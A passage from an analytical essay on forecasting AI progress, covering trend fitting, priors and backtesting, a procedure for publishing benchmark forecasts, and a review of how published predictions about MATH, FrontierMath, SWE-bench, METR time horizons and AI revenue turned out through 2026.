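weight of prior = data variance / (data variance + prior variance).

METR's last four horizons in the seven-model table give a growth rate of 2.10 log units a year, with a standard error of 0.40. The improvement rates of the 53 technologies average about 0.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If an analyst used the technology rates as a prior, the prior would get 88% of the weight, and the estimated doubling time would go from 120 days to about two years. Doubling the prior's standard deviation would shorten that to ten months. Either figure mostly reflects the prior, which comes largely from the prices of industrial chemicals. Readers can't see this from the final band, which may look reassuringly narrow, so the analyst should also publish the estimate without the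 prior.

### Checking whether the band is wide enough

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a band. The analyst estimates it by *backtesting* the method, which means making forecasts as in expanding-window validation and counting how many later scores fall inside each band.

A short record provides few independent tests, even when it yields many forecasts. For example, Farmer and Lafond's procedure produces 105 forecasts from a single 20-year series. Forecasts made in neighbouring years share most of their data and cover overlapping periods, so one unexpected jump can make many of them fail together.

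The ECI shows the problem on a smaller scale. A line fitted to the first seven of the 13 scores, up to October 2025, gives 95% intervals that contain all six later scores. But the six forecasts all use the same fitted slope, and five of the six scores were above the line. The much wider random-walk intervals also contain all six, so this test can't show which width is right.

Even independent tests of an error band accumulate slowly. If a supposed 95% band actually contains only 80% of outcomes, the chance that *n* independent outcomes all fall inside it is 0.8^*n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 14. For one-year forecasts that don't overlap, that takes 14 years.

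To account for overlap between forecasts, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial datasets from their model, with the same lengths as the real ones, and made the same forecasts on each. This showed how large the errors should be if the model were correct. An analyst of AI trends can do the same using the actual release dates. The simulation gives a fair standard for judging the observed errors, but it doesn't add independent evidence.

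### A procedure for publishing a forecast

1. Before fitting anything, write down the measure and its version, which models count, and the date on which the forecast will be checked.
2. Fit a straight line and a random walk with drift, using elapsed time. Calculate prediction intervals for both, and treat them as a narrow and a wide case.
3. Fit a state-space model to see how far the data favour one case over the other.
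4. Add two or three other plausible curves and combine the forecasts. Use equal weights unless the evidence for one curve is strong.
5. If a prior is needed, repeat the forecast with the prior half as wide and twice as wide, and publish the version without it.
6. Backtest the method, and report how many forecast periods did not overlap.
7. Avoid forecasting further ahead than the length of the record. When *τ* equals *T*, uncertainty about the drift contributes as much variance as all future shocks together, and beyond that it dominates.
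8. Publish the range with the central forecast, and state separately how likely a break or a change in the measure seems. That probability is a judgement, and no formula above supplies it.

An analyst with Epoch's 13 scores in June 2026 could have published a forecast of about 177 for June 2027, with a 95% range at least as wide as 171 to 183. The analyst could have added that the data didn't rule out the random walk's range of 165 to 190.

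## How have forecasts based on these trends turned out?

Forecasters have published dated predictions of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, and many of those dates have passed. A forecast was *too slow* if AI improved more by the date than the forecaster expected, and *too fast* if it improved less. Other forecasts were roughly right about a benchmark, but the benchmark was a poor guide to what people wanted to know.

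### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than forecast, but image classifiers improved less than expected at resisting pictures altered to fool them.

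The contest forecast was that scores on MATH would not pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt found even that surprisingly fast. Samotsvety, a forecasting group he hired separately, put the chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026 at about one in four.

The 50.3% result came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the forecast resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the forecast had resolved a day earlier, its 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

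Some forecasters did much better once they knew about Minerva. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the scores for June 2023. The MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. But superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other topics, at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, apparently because they had not taken Minerva into account.

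### Too slow in 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts were made for LEAP, a forecasting panel Todd joined in August 2025. For FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Todd's forecast for time horizons did better. Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about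 5 to 9, still looked on track in October.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how percentages grow. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny.

On the log-odds scale, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the best FrontierMath score gained 3.5 over about a year as it rose from 2% to 40.7%. Going from there to 94% takes another 3.1. At the same pace, AI would have reached 94% around November 2026, two months later than it did. The match may be partly luck, since Epoch corrected many of the benchmark's problems in June 2026, but a straight line in log-odds would have come far closer than a straight line in percentage points.

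Forecasts of AI revenue and of when AI would prove famous results were also too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027, but writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

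On 14 January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra abandoned that forecast on 5 March, after METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then guessed over 100 hours, if time horizons that long could still be measured.

According to Faisal, by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome was at the 80th percentile of that forecast. The March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high, so the January forecast, which Cotra had abandoned, was more accurate. At the current pace, the remaining six weeks of the year would add only about 12 hours.

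METR's January trend did better than either guess. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes with a doubling time of 131 days gives 36 hours for 20 November. This comparison isn't exact either, because METR had switched to a harder set of tasks by then.

In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project published forecasts from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and the forecasts missed in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They then inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's central guesses about Anthropic, which were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase.

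That outcome is an estimate. METR would not be surprised by an overall ratio of 1.3, which would reduce the AI contribution to 1.23 by the same calculation. The 4% also came from the model alone, before its users applied their own judgement. This result is good evidence that the model needed changing, but the size of the error is still uncertain.

### Too fast

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the best actual score at 74.5%. AI did not reach 85% until April 2026.

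How far progress fell short of the forecast depends on the starting score. Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, which means AI made only a fifth of the predicted gain. LessWrong contributor tdko wrote that the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, which would mean AI made half the predicted gain.

Other forecasters made the same mistake. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. Reaching 88% would have been hard even if, as some had argued, benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. All the models that Epoch had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve every problem that any of them had solved, and a few more.

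*AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 were also too fast overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

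The scenario's time-horizon forecast is harder to grade because there were two versions of it. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, tdko pointed out that the scenario's published graph showed 4 hours at the end of that year. But the graph, the only version readers saw, contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind it.

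Ryan Greenblatt also saw a good case for very fast progress in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that this might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and no model passed 8 hours until February 2026. Greenblatt considered this a serious possibility but gave no probability for it, so it was a scenario that didn't happen rather than a failed median forecast.

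Greenblatt then expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, although they had been doubling every 135 days in 2025. The data seemed consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by a return to the old pace. A commenter asked whether this put too much weight on one model. Starting from GPT-5, the 170-day forecast gives a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026, well under half of what METR found. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all beaten expectations.

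In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised against training more radiologists because AI would soon replace them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives that prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it as missed. The site tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Of the five settled by September 2026, four expected progress too soon, including a claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The fifth, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true on time. Bold claims like these rarely come from a fitted trend, so their failure is little evidence against trend lines.

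### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam argues that people who extrapolate METR's chart are forecasting the wrong thing. The main evidence is a 33-fold gap between predicted 80% horizons and those on OpenAI's internal work. Naam also gives a ratio of 133, but this is a less fair comparison because it sets OpenAI's figure against the estimated frontier on 1 September, not against the same model. That frontier was 26.7 hours, so the ratio of 133 implies an internal horizon of only about 12 minutes.

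The internal data come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Those figures confirm a large gap, but not its exact ratio. A 46% success rate at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a sixteenth of METR's work week. The 80% horizon depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, a slope β of 1 puts it at about 38 minutes, while Naam's 12 minutes requires a slope of about 0.55. A slope that shallow is plausible because success at OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of task, but with a steeper curve the gap at 80%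 could be a third as large.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the request was unclear or the idea didn't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. METR's tasks don't have this problem because they are all known to be possible. Naam's critics have raised this objection. They also argue that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check the last claim because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

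The way OpenAI measures success adds more uncertainty. In a September report, OpenAI said it had used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, estimated task lengths, and excluded uncertain outcomes from the results. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which METR's tests don't allow. Researchers had also begun giving agents more complex work, so success rates may understate how much the agents improved. METR's task times come from people new to the code, so the same task will count as shorter if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well.

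Naam's claim that real-world progress is also much slower has weaker support. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. If β is between 0.55 and 1, the 50% horizon doubled every 2.5 to 4.6 months, a range that includes METR's 3.6. Naam found slower growth at 80% success from June to October, which could happen if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable.

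If the internal horizon is growing at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap puts it about five doublings, or 18 months, behind the benchmark. If it is growing more slowly, the delay will keep increasing. One reason to expect slower growth, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work whose success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

METR had studied the same problem in August 2025, using 18 real issues that had taken the maintainers of two open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. It scored the agents' work with automatic tests and by hand, and the manual scores were much lower. Agents' horizons can also be longer than METR's estimate on some kinds of work. In March 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on very precisely specified projects, such as writing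 a C compiler.

For very long tasks, human hours may be a poor measure of difficulty. A team can divide a month-long project into smaller jobs, whereas a person debugging one failing test has to keep all the details in mind. Cotra suggests that AI agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might make steady progress on much larger projects by dividing them up, though probably not on all of them. If so, AI could do a year's work before its time horizon reaches a year, and a forecast based on the horizon would give too late a date.

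### Why the forecasts missed

The table converts forecast errors into lengths of time where possible. For time horizons, it uses METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, except for Greenblatt's forecast, which had its own doubling time.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error in time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | about 3 years too slow | Missed break |
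| Todd, FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | over a year too slow | Wrong slope |
| Redwood Research, horizon in November 2026 | 15 hours | about 40 hours | about 8 months too slow | Wrong slope |
| Cotra in January, horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours in November | about 4 months too slow | Wrong slope |
| Cotra in March, same question | over 100 hours | about 40 hours in November | at least 3 months too fast | Exhausted benchmark |
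| Lifland and colleagues, AI speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 | under 4% chance | 1.7, inferred | unclear | Missed break |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | about 8 months too fast | Exhausted benchmark |
| Comment in tdko's thread, 2025 | horizons fall behind the old trend before 8 to 16 hours | 12 hours, ahead of the old trend | no date given | Assumed ceiling |
| Benchmark horizon as a guide to OpenAI's work | 33 times the internal figure | | about 18 months too fast | Wrong measure |

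It can be hard to tell whether a forecast failed because it used the wrong slope or because it missed a break in the trend. Todd and Greenblatt both used slopes that were too low because they doubted that a recent acceleration would last, so their errors could be described either way. MATH is a clearer case of a missed break, since there were almost no earlier scores from which to estimate a slope.

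An exhausted benchmark can make forecasts too high or too low. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to keep rising quickly when few solvable problems remained. METR's January tasks were nearly exhausted by February, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise. Cotra didn't take that estimate literally and also counted how many long tasks the model had solved, but those tasks came from the same small set.

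Forecasters who assumed a ceiling did badly. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted failed within days of publication, and the commenter in tdko's thread who had also expected a sigmoid conceded that one more data point might prove the prediction wrong. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 essay against extrapolating METR's trend, now carries a 2026 note: "It looks like I was wrong!" These failures don't rule out a higher ceiling.

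### Are forecasters always too slow?

Most of the famous wrong forecasts expected AI milestones to come later than they did, some by years. But these forecasts are a biased sample, because people write about a forecast when the outcome surprises them, and different writers look for different surprises. Todd's review has many forecasts that expected progress to be too slow, while four of the five settled predictions at AI Forecast Ledger expected milestones too early.

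Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines also overcounts the ones that were too slow. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast that is too slow can be proven wrong long before its deadline, while one that is too fast can't be proven wrong until the deadline has passed. In October 2026, Todd already knew that the end-of-year forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies might be too high, but nobody could be sure before December.

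Surveys that fix their questions in advance and score all of them after the deadline avoid both problems. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is the best example:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
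| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. Measured in log-odds, AI made about half the predicted progress on SWE-bench Verified and almost twice the predicted progress on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The same forecasters predicted combined revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

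These forecasters expected unusually rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and their median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was higher than the 32% that Todd later predicted for the end of 2026. Forecasting errors have differed between groups. Superforecasters have consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress since 2022, while people who already expected rapid progress have made errors in both directions.

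Even a long list of forecasts that missed in the same direction would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they all cover the same few years. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, and probably raised revenue too, so anyone who didn't foresee those models made forecasts that were too slow on every question.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten forecasters have no bias. Let *S* be how much faster AI progress is than a neutral forecast, and let *uᵢ* be how much faster than neutral forecaster *i* predicts. The forecast is too slow whenever *S* is greater than *uᵢ*. If *S* and the ten *u*s all come from the same bell curve, then all ten forecasts are too slow exactly when *S* is the largest of the 11 numbers, which has a probability of

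1/11 ≈ 9%.

If the ten errors were independent, the probability of all ten falling in the same direction by chance would be 1 in 1,024, and they would be very strong evidence of bias. Because the errors share a history, they are only modest evidence of it.

A forecaster who assumed that forecasts are always too slow and raised every estimate would have done better on MATH and FrontierMath but worse on SWE-bench Verified. Reacting strongly to the latest result has also led to errors in both directions, as Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 and Cotra's after Opus 4.6 show. The AI Futures Project made a larger revision in November 2026, and the biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments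 deliberately slow development.
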